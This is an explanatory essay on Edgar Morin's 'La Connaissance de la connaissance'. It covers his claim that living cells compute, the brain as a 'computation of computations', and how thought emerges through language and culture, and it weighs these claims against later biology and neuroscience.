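# Edgar Morin on computation, thought and the mind in "La Connaissance de la connaissance"

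## What is the book about, and what does a reader need to know first?

*La Connaissance de la connaissance* ("The Knowledge of Knowledge") is a 1986 book by the French philosopher and sociologist Edgar Morin about the origin and limits of knowledge. Morin starts at a much more basic level than philosophers usually do, arguing that every living cell already computes. In his account, the human brain performs further computation on top of that of its cells, and thought arises from this activity but can't be reduced to it. He found the digital computer a useful but insufficient model for much of this.

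Morin fought in the French Resistance, where he replaced his family name, Nahoum, with Morin. In 1951 the French Communist Party expelled him, and in the same year he joined the CNRS, France's national research centre, which left him free to write on almost anything, from death and cinema to biology. He died in Paris on 29 May 2026, aged 104. The date of 29 June in Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales's *Biography Edgar Morin* is a mistake, because Boursorama's *Mort d'Edgar Morin, monument centenaire de la vie intellectuelle française* (2026) reported his death on 30 May, and Tageblatt's *Hommage à Edgar Morin* (2026), from early June, also gives 29 May.

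### The third volume of six

The book is the third volume of *La Méthode* ("The Method"), a work of some 2,500 pages that Morin published between 1977 and 2004. Its six volumes cover, in order, physical nature (1977), life (1980), knowledge (1986), ideas (1991), humanity (2001) and ethics (2004). Morin chose this order because he wanted to root human beings in biology and biology in physics. Solana Ruiz (1997), in *Cerebro, espíritu, conocimiento y psiquismo*, stresses that, for Morin, rooting one level in another does not mean reducing it to that level.

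According to the historian of ideas Bosse Holmqvist in *¿Una nueva ciencia?* (2022), Morin starts to ground knowledge in biology in the second volume of *La méthode*, where a living being's distinction between itself and everything else already has a cognitive side, and completes the work in the third. The fourth volume then turns to society, language, logic and the assumptions behind theories. The 1991 paperback of the third volume is subtitled "Livre premier, Anthropologie de la connaissance" (Book One, Anthropology of Knowledge), so a reader should expect half of a pair. Holmqvist complains that the third volume, published in 1986, ties thought too closely to the anatomy of the brain and plays down its social side. Morin's plan to take up society in the fourth volume explains some of that imbalance, but probably not all of it.

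Morin had drafted a different third volume before this one but lost the manuscript. It turned up in his archive decades later and came out in 2021, for his hundredth birthday.

Readers without French have few translations to choose from. *Complexity and Philosophy* lists an English edition of the first volume, *Method: The Nature of Nature*, which Peter Lang published in New York in 1992. In 2026, Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales still described the work as only partially translated, and that volume was their only English reference. The volume on knowledge is available in Spanish. In English, the nearest thing to an introduction is Morin's shorter writing, including a 2022 collection of 32 essays.

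### What Morin wants to know

Morin (2004), in *La epistemología de la complejidad*, considers what must be true of living beings, brains and cultures for there to be any knowledge at all, and how far knowledge can examine itself. He argues that several things keep a check on knowledge, each of them necessary but none enough by itself. He therefore rejects the usual picture of science, in which knowledge rests on two foundations, which he compares to thrones. In that picture, observation supplies the data and logic holds the theories together.

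The brain is one of the conditions of knowledge that Morin describes. It sits inside the skull, with no direct contact with the world. When light strikes the retina, specialised cells analyse the stimulus, nerves carry it onward in coded form, and the brain turns the code into a representation. A perception is therefore a translation, and a theory is a further translation of perceptions. The conditions that make knowledge possible also limit it, and Morin credits Kant with discovering this by reflection long before anyone could show it by experiment.

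Stimulating certain areas of the brain can revive memories so vividly that people experience them as perceptions. Morin goes further and concludes that perception and hallucination have no intrinsic difference, and that we can tell them apart only by communicating with other people. But the evidence shows only that the brain can produce both experiences by the same means. A perceived object usually changes in a regular way when the perceiver walks around it or picks it up, and a hallucinated one need not, so even a person alone has some way to test the difference.

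Culture is another condition of knowledge, since people think with a language and concepts that they did not invent. Morin is wary of making too much of this, because the social origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true. He recalls that the Communist politician Laurent Casanova dismissed Sartre's existentialism as the expression of a petty bourgeoisie squeezed between the workers and the bourgeoisie. Sartre replied that this might be so, but that it did not make existentialism true or false.

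In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Morin extends this result to every sufficiently rich system of concepts. He says that any such system must raise questions that only something outside it can answer. This extension is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems with rules of proof, and a theory of the brain is not one.

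Knowledge can examine itself without end, but never from outside. Morin wants the sciences of the brain, the social sciences, the history of ideas and logic to study one another, with the results of each able to change the principles on which the others work. This is circular, since brains produce brain science, but the circularity is harmless as long as one discipline can correct another. Morin gives no rule for cases where the disciplines disagree, and he admits this when he writes that complexity offers no master key.

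### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the book's language comes from engineering and biology. In September 1969 Jonas Salk, the developer of the first polio vaccine, invited Morin to his research institute in La Jolla, California, and Morin stayed into 1970. According to Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales, he became interested in information theory, cybernetics and systems theory there. Pena-Vega (2011), in *L'émergence d'un nouveau mode de pensée*, suspects that his interest in self-organising systems went back to the 1950s, when he was discussing such matters in the circle around the journal *Arguments*.

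Morin took the idea of feedback from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, which is the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, gave him a notion of information as whatever removes an uncertainty for a receiver. He also took a comparison between artificial and living machines from the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 2005 talk, *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, Morin explains that an artificial machine has very reliable parts but begins to wear out as soon as it starts to run. Living machines last despite having unreliable parts, such as proteins that soon degrade, because they keep replacing them.

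The boldest idea Morin borrows comes from the biologist Humberto Maturana, whom he quotes in the 1986 volume: "Living, as a process, is a process of cognition." If that is right, knowledge existed before brains did, and a theory of knowledge has to start with the cell.

Holmqvist has two reservations about these debts. First, Morin insists that all science depends on its social and historical setting, but he seldom applies the point to the sciences he likes, and in the third volume he adopts the concept of computation uncritically. Second, Holmqvist finds the main pattern of thought, in which opposites need each other, already in Morin's books from the 1950s, when he took it from Hegel, not biology. So where Morin presents a conclusion as the lesson of recent science, he may have held it long before he encountered the science, and it then needs independent support.

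Morin discussed the ideas with others for years before he published them. For almost two decades he ran a seminar on Thursday mornings in the rue de la Tour in Paris. Pena-Vega's list of those who came to debate includes the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco, the mathematician René Thom, the biophysicist Henri Atlan and the chemist Ilya Prigogine. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini led the seminar with Morin for a time. In 1974–1975 it dealt with self-organising systems. By the later 1970s some participants found it too enamoured of science. From 1984 to 1986, as the third volume was taking shape, the sessions dealt with the knowledge of knowledge and its social, cultural and historical conditions.

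### Emergence, recursion and dialogic

Three general concepts recur throughout *La Méthode*, and Morin uses each in a sense of his own.

**Emergence** is the appearance of properties that an organised whole has but its parts lack, and that can act back on those parts. Morin's simplest example is water, which has qualities that neither hydrogen nor oxygen has separately. The two gases also have qualities that water lacks, such as hydrogen's ability to burn.

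How much this proves depends on the definition of emergence. In a 1977 definition that Solana Ruiz quotes, emergent properties are new compared with those of the components taken in isolation or arranged differently. Hardly any reductionist would object to that. In the 2005 talk, Morin makes the stronger claim that no one can deduce an emergent property from the qualities of the parts. Water is a poor example of this, because chemists can calculate many of its properties from the physics of its nuclei and electrons, provided that they include how these interact. The dispute depends on whether "the parts" includes the relations between them. Philosophers distinguish weak emergence, which is compatible with such a calculation, from strong emergence, which rules it out even in principle, and Morin's examples mostly establish the weak kind.

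**Recursion** is a loop in which the products of a process are needed to produce the process itself. (In programming, the word means a procedure that calls itself.) It is easy to confuse with feedback, which a heating system illustrates. When the room reaches 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the boiler off, and when the room cools, the thermostat turns it on again. This is feedback because the effect, warmth, acts on its own cause, so cold weather outside leads to heat inside. It is not recursion, because the warmth did not build the boiler, and the boiler would still be there if someone disconnected the thermostat.

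Society is a similar case. People produce it by dealing with one another, and it gives them the language and upbringing they need to deal with one another as they do. Morin imagines a neutron bomb that kills everyone in France but spares the buildings. The Élysée Palace, the law courts and the archives would still stand, but French society would be gone. A recursive process stops if its product is removed. The loop involves no causal paradox because it takes time, with one generation making the society that forms the next.

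**Dialogic** is Morin's name for a relation between two principles that need each other, compete and conflict at once. The human body, for example, stays alive both by producing new cells and by letting old ones die, though the two processes work against each other. Tumours can form if too few cells die, and Morin says that too many deaths result in a disease such as Parkinson's or Alzheimer's. Morin differs from Hegel in holding that the conflict never resolves into a higher unity.

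Morin sometimes writes as if dialogic meant accepting contradictions. He says that the law of the excluded middle reaches its limit in a case like Spinoza, who was both Jewish and not Jewish. (The law he states there, that a thing cannot be both A and not-A, is actually the law of non-contradiction.) But ordinary logic has no difficulty with this example, since Spinoza was Jewish by descent and no longer a member of the Amsterdam Jewish community after it expelled him. Solana Ruiz offers a more careful reading, in which calling two things complementary and opposed "at once" involves a change of viewpoint, because they appear complementary from one angle and opposed from another. Read this way, dialogic is good advice about describing complicated things and requires no change to logic.

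### Neither the parts alone nor the whole alone

Morin uses these concepts to reject two ways of explaining anything organised. The first, reductionism, explains the whole by its parts. He objects that such an explanation can get every detail right and still fail to explain the whole. Suppose a demon could track every electron in the brains and bodies of Julius Caesar and his legionaries. It would still understand nothing of the conquest of Gaul, because that event makes sense only in terms of Rome and the Gallic tribes.

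Holism makes the opposite mistake of dissolving the parts in the whole, which Morin regards as another form of reduction. Parts keep some independence and can even ruin the whole by doing their own job well, as when the immune system attacks a transplanted heart and the patient dies. A whole is more than the sum of its parts because new qualities appear, but it is also less because organisation suppresses some of what the parts could do. For example, each cell of the body contains the complete set of genes but uses only a few of them, and laws and police prevent some things that individuals might otherwise do. Holmqvist sees a political motive in this defence of the parts, which is plausible given Morin's break with Stalinism.

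Morin recommends instead that the investigator go back and forth between the parts and the whole, as each pass should improve the next. The idea goes back to a remark of Pascal's that he liked to quote: one cannot know the parts without knowing the whole, or the whole without knowing the parts.

### The word "esprit"

The French word *esprit* can mean mind, spirit or wit. The English version of the 2005 talk uses "spirit", which can suggest a soul, though Morin guards against this by adding the Latin *mens*. "Mind" is the better translation. By it he means the sphere of thought and consciousness, which he describes as an activity of the brain. He opposes both those who try to explain everything about the mind from neurons and those who treat the brain as little more than a television set for a mind that comes from elsewhere. He calls brain and mind a uniduality, a pair that can be neither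 separated nor reduced one to the other. He also argues that a brain is not enough to produce a mind, which emerges from the relation between a brain and a culture. Without the language and learning that a culture provides, he thinks human beings would rank among the lowest of the primates.

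## In what sense does a living cell compute?

Morin uses "computation" for any operation that joins and separates signs, symbols or forms to deal with a problem. Calculation, the usual meaning of the word, is only one kind. Sorting letters by postcode would also count. The definition does not depend on what the system is made of, so a cell could meet it just as a machine could.

### Four components

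Solana Ruiz explains that Morin starts from the digital computer and finds four components in it. A computer works on information in the form of yes-or-no differences, and with suitable instruments it can gather more from its surroundings. Symbols carry the information, so a machine handles marks that stand for a temperature, for example, and not the temperature itself. A memory stores the symbols, and rules control what the machine does with them. An organisation with all four components is a general problem solver, a term that was first the name of a computer program from the late 1950s.

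Morin then looks for the same components in the cell. DNA is the memory. The molecules along it form a pattern of similarities and differences, which counts as information because the cell responds differently to different sequences. A stored sequence does nothing by itself. Morin calls it an engram, or memory trace, and says that the cell turns it into an active programme that governs the cell's internal chemistry. In this way the cell deals with feeding, defence, repair, reproduction and survival in general.

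The word "symbol" fits the genetic code best. To build a protein, the cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and reads the copy three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid. Four letters make 64 possible triplets (4 × 4 × 4), more than enough for the twenty standard amino acids and a stop signal. Adaptor molecules connect each triplet to its amino acid. No law of chemistry fixes the pairing, and biologists have changed some adaptors so that a triplet brings in a different amino acid.

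Molecular biologists were calling DNA a programme well before 1986. Morin (1982), in *Ciência com consciência*, objects that they put both memory and programme into one molecule and forget the apparatus that uses them. He thinks the whole cell computes, and he is right, because DNA alone makes nothing and the genes a cell uses depend on the state of the rest of the cell. Stars and whirlpools organise themselves and keep their form for some time, but Morin does not say that they compute, because they have no such apparatus.

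### Joining and separating

Morin thinks every computation consists of two basic operations, separating and joining. Separating includes selecting, rejecting, opposing and marking off. Joining includes linking, coordinating, treating two things as the same and making one thing conditional on another. A computer that searches a list for a name separates the entries that differ from the name and identifies the one that matches. A receptor on a cell does something similar when it binds one kind of molecule and not others.

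Morin concludes that the operations have the same nature in computers and cells. A computer's operations are explicit because a programmer has stated them as logic, whereas a cell's are implicit, or "pre-logical", because their rules exist only in the shapes and reactions of molecules.

The fact that a cell separates and joins things proves little by itself, since a sieve also separates things and glue also joins them. Morin's definition of computation also requires signs and a problem, so a sieve doesn't qualify. The argument therefore depends on whether a cell really has signs.

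### A bacterium and its sugar

Morin's claim is easier to judge with an example, though the one used here is not his. It comes from work on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that François Jacob and Jacques Monod published in 1961, and from later research that built on it.

*E. coli* prefers glucose but can also live on lactose, the sugar in milk. To use lactose, it needs a transport protein to bring the sugar in through the membrane and an enzyme to split it. Making these proteins when there is no lactose would waste energy, and a repressor protein normally prevents this by binding to the DNA in front of their genes and blocking the copying machinery.

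The block is not perfect, so the cell always has a few molecules of both proteins. When lactose appears outside, a little gets in, and the enzyme turns some of it into a related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose binds to the repressor, which changes shape and comes off the DNA. The cell then copies the genes and builds the proteins, and more lactose enters. If glucose is also present, the cell blocks the transport protein and makes little of the enzyme. It therefore produces both proteins in large amounts only when lactose is present and glucose is not.

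| Morin's term | In the bacterium |
|---|---|
| Information | Whether lactose is present, and whether glucose is |
| Symbol | Allolactose, which stands for the lactose outside |
| Memory | The stored genes for the transport protein and the enzyme |
| Rules | If there is lactose and no glucose, make the proteins |
| Separating | The repressor responds to allolactose and not to most other molecules |
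| Joining | The cell combines the two conditions and links the result to production |

There is good reason to call allolactose a sign, at least in a modest sense, and not just a cause like any other chemical. Laboratories often use a synthetic compound, IPTG, that removes the repressor in the same way, although the bacterium can't digest it. Cells that receive IPTG make the equipment for digesting lactose even when there is no lactose. The signal can thus occur without the thing it normally indicates, and it makes sense to call the result a mistake.

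### "I compute, therefore I am"

Morin calls the act by which a living being computes itself and its surroundings *computo*, Latin for "I compute". He uses it to rework Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as *computo ergo sum*, "I compute, therefore I am". Campero (2017), in *Del infinito a la vida*, quotes Morin's view of the original. Morin admired Descartes for founding the subject in its own language, that of "I am", but regretted that Descartes then split subject from object and did not place the subject in a living individual.

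The "therefore" means something different in each version. Descartes finds a reason to be certain that he exists. Morin means that a bacterium, which has no doubts about its existence, would soon cease to exist if it stopped computing. His formula is about what keeps a living thing alive, so it can't replace Descartes's as an answer to the sceptic.

The *computo* refers both to the cell itself and to what lies outside it. The cell treats its own molecules as objects that belong to it, and it also deals with external events. In both cases it acts for its own sake, and this requires it to be accurate, since a cell that takes a poison for food may die. On this view, objectivity begins as a requirement of self-interest. Morin says that the principle of desire must respect the principle of reality for the desire to be satisfied.

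This is a good argument, but it covers only errors that do harm. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass will usually be wrong, but it may still outlive one that waits for better evidence, so a bias can serve self-interest as well as the truth can.

Morin's notion of the subject, which he derives from the *computo*, does not require consciousness. A subject is a being that computes by itself and for itself, and so puts itself at the centre of its world. A computer, by contrast, works for the people who built it. Morin illustrates this notion with cell division. The two daughter cells have the same genes and almost the same chemistry, yet each feeds and maintains itself, and neither can take the other's place. Each is a subject because of its position, not because of any unique quality. Similarly, everyone can say "I", but only for themselves.

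The immune system is another example, because it distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones without the person knowing. Morin therefore calls the bacterium a subject without consciousness. He thinks feeling arrived much later, with the nervous systems of birds and mammals, and he rejects the idea that particles have any consciousness.

Morin says that a subject may also act for its offspring, its family or its society, and may even sacrifice itself for them. This fits the facts but makes the theory hard to test, because a cell that saves itself and a cell that dies for its relatives both confirm it. Evolutionary biology has an account that is easier to test and does not involve a subject. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping tends to spread when *rB > C*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper.

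Morin's definition of "subject" picks out something real, since a bacterium can die and so has something to lose, but it does not show that being a bacterium feels like anything. When he calls the cell's computation "egoistic", the word is best read in the thin sense he gives it.

### From computing to knowing

Morin argues that because the cell is a computing being and the basis of all life, to live is to compute. To compute is to know, he continues, so to live is to know. He adds that knowledge always involves computation but is not reducible to it.

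The weak point is the premise that to compute is to know. Even if all knowledge involves computation, it doesn't follow that all computation is knowledge. A pocket calculator computes, in Morin's sense as in the ordinary one, but hardly anyone would say it knows arithmetic. Morin needs a further premise, that computation becomes knowledge when a being uses it to keep itself alive in a world it can get wrong. He probably means this, since he says that being, doing and knowing are not yet distinct in the cell. Knowledge of this kind is closer to knowing how to swim than to knowing that Paris is in France, because the bacterium can use lactose without having any beliefs about it.

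This reading lets Morin trace his idea of perception as translation back to the cell, because the bacterium does not copy its surroundings either. Lactose from outside affects the genes only by way of a change in the shape of a repressor protein, and that change does not resemble lactose, just as the word "milk" does not resemble milk.

In Morin's view, therefore, no knowledge is absolute, but a translation can still be good or bad. He defines true knowledge as the adequacy of a representation, idea or theory to a situation or organisation in the world of phenomena, and describes it as a reconstruction that simulates the phenomenon. He also argues that a knower must be separate from its object, or there would be nothing to know, but must share a world with it to receive any signal from it.

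### Kant's forms as products of evolution

Kant argued that the mind organises experience using forms it does not get from experience, such as space, time and causality. Morin agrees, and he argues that individuals are born with these forms because their species acquired them from experience as it evolved. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had made much the same argument in 1941.

Morin's account of how this happened begins with animals' need to find food, since they can't make their own as plants do. They have to move about in an uncertain and dangerous world, which requires knowledge, and that knowledge helps them move better. Over many generations, senses, muscles and behaviour shaped one another, and a network of nerve cells developed between sensing and moving. This network became the brain, which then took control of both. Morin supposes that during this process animals also absorbed principles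 of order from their surroundings and turned them into ways of organising knowledge.

He also points out that in the embryo the nervous system develops from the ectoderm, the outer layer, which also produces the skin. This is not evidence that the mind is suited to knowing the world, since skin has the same origin and no knowledge, but it is a neat image of a brain formed through contact with the world.

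"Absorbed" is also the wrong word for what natural selection does. Selection removes variants that do badly, so it favours forms of knowledge that were good enough for the lives our ancestors led. Our sense of space works well for throwing a stone, but physicists had to give up Euclidean geometry to describe gravity. So Morin goes too far when he says that the order of the whole cosmos is in some way present in the part that knows it. Elsewhere he more carefully leaves room for a deeper reality that we can't know and claims only "a certain reality" for the world of phenomena.

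A Kantian would have a different complaint. Kant asked what entitles us to apply causality to everything we experience, and a history of how we came to do so does not answer that question. The history also relies on causes and time, which makes the argument circular. Morin accepts such circles, but he should then claim only to have explained the origin of Kant's forms, not to have justified them.

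### Model or metaphor?

Most biologists would describe the lactose system as regulation. Calling it computation adds a description of the task, but no further explanation of how the parts work, because the repressor, the genes and the sugars already explain the result. Quite different molecules could carry out the rule "lactose and not glucose", and a biologist can use the rule to compare them or to say that a cell has made an error. A thermostat also follows a rule and can go wrong, so this advantage is not limited to living things.

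Morin claims too much when he says that in living things there is no action, operation or interaction without computation. Oxygen diffuses into a bacterium simply because there is more of it outside, and no sign or rule is involved. If that counts as computation, calling the lactose switch a computation no longer distinguishes it from diffusion.

Morin's favourite evidence is a 1974 experiment in which Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractive and a repellent chemical at the same time. The bacteria followed whichever had the stronger effect, so they must somehow combine the two signals. Morin cites this as proof that a bacterium "decides" in ambiguous situations. *A vida, o homem e a máquina* is more cautious and says the experiment shows, at most, that the cell processes information. This seems right, because adding up two opposed signals is a computation in a quite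 strict sense, but deciding as people do takes more than that.

Montévil observes that the comparison between living beings and computers has spread widely since the physicist Erwin Schrödinger cautiously introduced it, but has rarely had a precise technical meaning. He prefers to start from the history of living things, whose regularities are precarious and depend on that history. The Argentine anthropologist Carlos Reynoso questioned the precision of Morin's work as a whole in books including *Modelos o metáforas* ("Models or Metaphors"). Viguri Axpe (2019) explains in *Science of complexity vs. complex thinking* that Reynoso judges Morin by the conceptual rigour of the complexity sciences, which build mathematical and computer models of systems with many interacting parts.

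By that standard, the computing cell is not yet a model. Morin matches the parts of a cell with the parts of a computer, so the comparison is more than a loose metaphor, but he never says which function a cell computes or what observation would prove him wrong. Solana Ruiz (2020), in *¿Edgar Morin, un reduccionista biologista y fisicalista?*, maintains, as he did in 2011, that several of Reynoso's criticisms rest on misreadings, but the lack of a testable prediction is still a gap. Burotto and Ganga-Contreras, in *La méthode de Morin*, describe Reynoso as Morin's opponent par excellence and accept that the work has failings, but they look for value in its separate elements. The computing cell can be treated this way, because the idea that cells use signs and can make mistakes does not depend on the claim that everything in them is computation.

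Morin's nearest allies, Maturana and his colleague Francisco Varela, described life as autopoiesis, the process by which a system continually produces the parts that produce it. They denied that talk of information or coding explains this process. Morin found their account too narrow because it put self-production ahead of reproduction, and he added the computing apparatus that they had left out. Recent work has taken up both approaches. *Exploring Cognition through Morphological Info-Computational Framework* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2024) treats cognition as an ability of all living beings, from single cells upwards, and describes it computationally. Cognition without neurons also has experimental support. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed a slime mould, which is a single giant cell, to cold, dry air at regular intervals. It slowed down each time, and often slowed again when the next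 exposure was due, even if none came. This supports Morin's view that a cell can store and use information about its world, though not his claim that it is a subject.

### Does this reduce people to biology?

If knowledge begins in the cell, human beings may seem to be nothing more than complicated animals. The Spanish theologian Juan Luis Ruiz de la Peña accused Morin of this view in 1983, based on Morin's earlier books. He grouped Morin with Monod and the sociobiologist Edward O. Wilson, and said Morin reduced anthropology to biology and biology to physics. His evidence included a passage in which Morin calls for the human sphere to be "articulated" with the biological one, and both with the physical.

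Solana Ruiz replies that articulating is not the same as reducing. Morin holds that matter, life and humanity share the same substance, since there is no special living matter, but differ in organisation, and that culture, language and mind emerged only during human evolution. This reply refutes the charge that Morin overlooks what is distinctive about people, but it would rule out reduction altogether only if this were strong emergence.

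Part of the dispute was a real disagreement rather than a misunderstanding. Ruiz de la Peña believed there is something in human beings beyond nature, and Solana Ruiz agrees that Morin recognises no human essence apart from life and the physical world.

The opposite objection is a bigger problem for Morin. He describes the cell in human terms, such as "know", "decide" and "egoistic", and then finds the roots of human knowledge in the cell. Some of the continuity between the two may come from the vocabulary alone. The lactose switch and the slime mould show that part of it is real, but they are evidence only that a cell registers, combines and stores signals, which is much less than knowing.

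## How does thought arise from the brain, and are brain and mind one thing or two?

A neuron is a living cell, so in Morin's account it already computes. The brain then works on the results its neurons produce, which is why he calls its activity a "computation of computations".

### Cells that work on the results of other cells

Vision is an example of what Morin means. Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that fire strongly when the eye sees a line at one particular angle. Cells earlier on the path from the eye respond only to small round patches of light or dark, so none of them can detect a line alone. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the cortical cell adds up the signals of several earlier cells whose patches lie in a row.

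New abilities appear at each level, as in this case, and Morin holds that higher levels also act on lower ones. There is good evidence for this too. In 1985 Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone showed monkeys two objects within the area covered by a single visual cell. The cell responded mainly to whichever object the monkey was attending to, although the image on the retina stayed the same.

The brain's computation consists of neurons signalling to one another in an organised way. No separate device reads their results, though the phrase "computation of computations" may suggest one. The phrase also blurs the difference between two things that a neuron does. It regulates its own genes and chemistry to stay alive, which is living computation in Morin's sense, and it sends signals to other cells. These are connected, since a neuron has to make new proteins to help store a lasting memory. But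 a cell that detects a line does so using only its neighbours' signals. Even if every neuron were a subject, as Morin believes, that would do little to explain how an animal sees.

### Programmes and strategies

In his 1991 article *The Emergence of Thought*, Morin distinguishes a programme from a strategy. A programme is a fixed sequence of operations towards a goal, and it works only if the surroundings stay much the same. A strategy changes as risks and opportunities arise.

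Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen described something close to a pure programme in 1938. When an egg rolls out of the nest, a greylag goose reaches over it and draws it back with the underside of its bill. If someone removes the egg halfway through the movement, the goose usually completes it. Morin's examples of strategy are tits, mice and squirrels that get past one obstacle after another when an experimenter blocks their way to food.

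Morin thinks the brain works mainly by strategies, because a programme is a fixed sequence and would fail at the first surprise. Strategies still use programmes, however. Solana Ruiz notes that Morin regards many of the computations in and between neurons as automatic, which leaves the animal free to deal with what is new, much as a practised driver thinks about the route and not the pedals. Morin therefore defines intelligence as the ability to combine strategies and programmes suitably in complex conditions.

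In primates, and above all in humans, innate programmes have become fewer, while innate structures for working out strategies have grown. Morin therefore holds that heredity supports learning, because the more abilities an animal is born with, the more it can learn.

However, Morin also attributes strategies to plants, such as the radish that secretes a poison against its neighbours' roots, so strategy alone can't distinguish a brain. The line between programme and strategy isn't sharp either. "If the way is blocked, try the left" is a fixed rule, but an animal that follows it will behave differently in different places. A more useful question is how far an animal can cope with situations that neither its genes nor its past has prepared it for, and that is a matter of degree.

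Morin adds that feeling helps intelligence as well as disturbing it. Attachment to others creates a need to communicate, and curiosity leads an animal to explore beyond its immediate needs. Later research on decisions is consistent with this. In the 1990s, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described patients with damage to the front of the brain who still did well on intelligence tests but had blunted emotions and made ruinous choices in their own lives.

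### Two halves and three layers

Morin's account of the brain's anatomy relies on the neuroscience of the 1960s to the early 1980s, and not all of it has lasted.

The most secure part is the work of Roger Sperry and his colleagues on people with severe epilepsy. To stop seizures from spreading, surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. If a word appeared briefly to the left of where a patient was looking, only the right hemisphere received it. The patient would usually report seeing nothing, because speech depended on the left hemisphere, yet the left hand could pick out the named object by touch. These results stand, but researchers still disagree about whether the operation leaves one conscious mind or two. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate the location of something anywhere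 in view, in words or with either hand, but could not compare objects on opposite sides.

Morin's contrast between the hemispheres goes far beyond this evidence. In Solana Ruiz's summary, the left is analytical, abstract, calculating, masculine, technical and Western, while the right is intuitive, concrete, artistic, feminine and Eastern. Speech usually depends more on the left hemisphere and spatial attention more on the right, but almost any complex task uses both. In 2013 Jared Nielsen and colleagues examined brain scans of about a thousand people and found no sign that some are "left-brained" overall and others "right-brained". A 2008 review by Iris Sommer and colleagues found no difference between the sexes in how strongly language favours the left hemisphere.

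Morin was right that the hemispheres can take over some of each other's functions. Children who lose the left hemisphere early often learn to speak with the right. He also cites Tadanobu Tsunoda, who reported that people raised speaking Japanese process animal sounds and music in the left hemisphere, whatever their ancestry. Other laboratories had trouble repeating this result, which would be striking evidence that culture shapes the brain if it were confirmed.

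The three layers come from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who described a reptilian core for basic drives, an early mammalian layer for emotion and a more recent cortex for reasoning. In his account, evolution added each layer on top of the previous one. Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose criticism Mind Matters reports, calls this a myth, and specialists in brain evolution generally agree with her. Fish have counterparts of the supposedly reptilian parts, and reptiles have a simple cortex. Evolution enlarged and rewired old structures more than it added new ones.

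Some of Morin's conclusions do not depend on this anatomy. He used MacLean's scheme to argue that reason does not permanently control emotion and impulse. This is still plausible because the brain's systems for emotion and reasoning overlap and affect one another, but the argument must now rest on evidence of that kind instead of on layers. Jonas (2013), reporting a lecture on the book by the Brazilian professor José Roque Junges, describes a broader picture that does not depend on three layers either, in which hierarchy, several competing centres and anarchy coexist in one brain.

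His educational proposal is harder to defend. Morin wanted schools to develop a "cerebral ambidexterity" in both sexes by training the abilities of each hemisphere. Pupils should practise both analysis and synthesis, but not because each belongs to one half of the brain. He also lists the two hemispheres and three layers among the sources of uncertainty in human knowledge, and that item would need a new basis. His ideas about the computation of computations and the uniduality of brain and mind don't depend on either the two-hemisphere or the three-layer account.

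### From computation to thought

Morin calls human thought "cogitation". It arises from the brain's computation, then uses and transforms that computation. To show the continuity between the two, he pairs the simple forms of separating and joining in computation with their forms in thought. Solana Ruiz reports many of these pairs, including the following.

| Basic operation | In computation | In thought |
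|---|---|---|
| Separating | Selection | Affirmation |
| Separating | Exclusion | Negation |
| Separating | Opposition | Contradiction |
| Separating | Delimitation | Definition |
| Joining | Dependence | Causality |
| Joining | Coordination | Linking words and ideas in discourse |
| Joining | Conditional association | "If … then" |

The resemblances are real, but the two operations in each row also differ greatly. A bacterium that makes an enzyme when lactose arrives is acting on a condition. Someone who says "If the bridge is closed, we'll be late" can consider the condition, and perhaps doubt it, without believing it or acting on it. A cell can exclude only a molecule that is present, whereas "There's no milk" is about something absent, and another person can deny it. The table shows which operations correspond, but not how a brain gets from one kind to the other.

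### What language and culture add

Morin argues that thought arises from the brain mainly through language. Once people can name an operation of the mind, they can store it, communicate it, criticise it and become conscious of it. They can then think about ideas as well as things.

Morin stresses what linguists call double articulation. Sounds that mean nothing by themselves combine into words, and words combine into sentences. English "cat", "tack" and "act" consist of the same three sounds in different orders. A few dozen sounds can therefore form an unlimited number of sentences, which no system of separate calls could match. Morin supposes that early humans used such calls, along with gestures, until their social life became too complex for these to suffice. He admits that nobody knows what events produced language.

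Morin cites Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned dozens of signs from Allen and Beatrix Gardner, to show how close other animals come to human thought. He credits her with a rudimentary syntax and even with metaphor, because she used the sign for "dirty" to insult someone who had annoyed her. The syntax is doubtful. In 1979 Herbert Terrace and colleagues studied recordings of another signing chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs followed prompts from his teachers and his longer sequences mostly repeated the same signs. If the same was true of Washoe, the gap between animal intelligence and human thought is wider than Morin believed, and language is even more important.

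Morin goes further and calls thought inseparable from language, and consciousness inseparable from thought. By consciousness he means thought that reflects on itself, so his claim allows that a dog feels pain. But "inseparable" is too strong. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men who had lost most of their grammar after brain damage. They struggled to work out from a sentence who had done what to whom, but they could still subtract and knew that the order of the numbers mattered.

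Language may matter more for learning certain ways of thinking than for using them later. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a conventional language and communicated in gestures of their own. These adults used money and lived among people who counted, yet they could not reliably match the exact number of objects in groups of more than three. Morin leaves some room for such distinctions, because he also counts processes below the level of language as thought.

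A culture supplies rules and knowledge as well as language. In Morin's account, the brain follows inherited rules, rules imprinted by the culture and sometimes rules the person has worked out from experience. Reading is a good test of cultural imprinting, since writing is far too recent for the brain to have evolved for it. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues compared adults who could and could not read, and found that literacy had strengthened the response to written words in an area of the left visual cortex, including in people who had learned to read only as adults.

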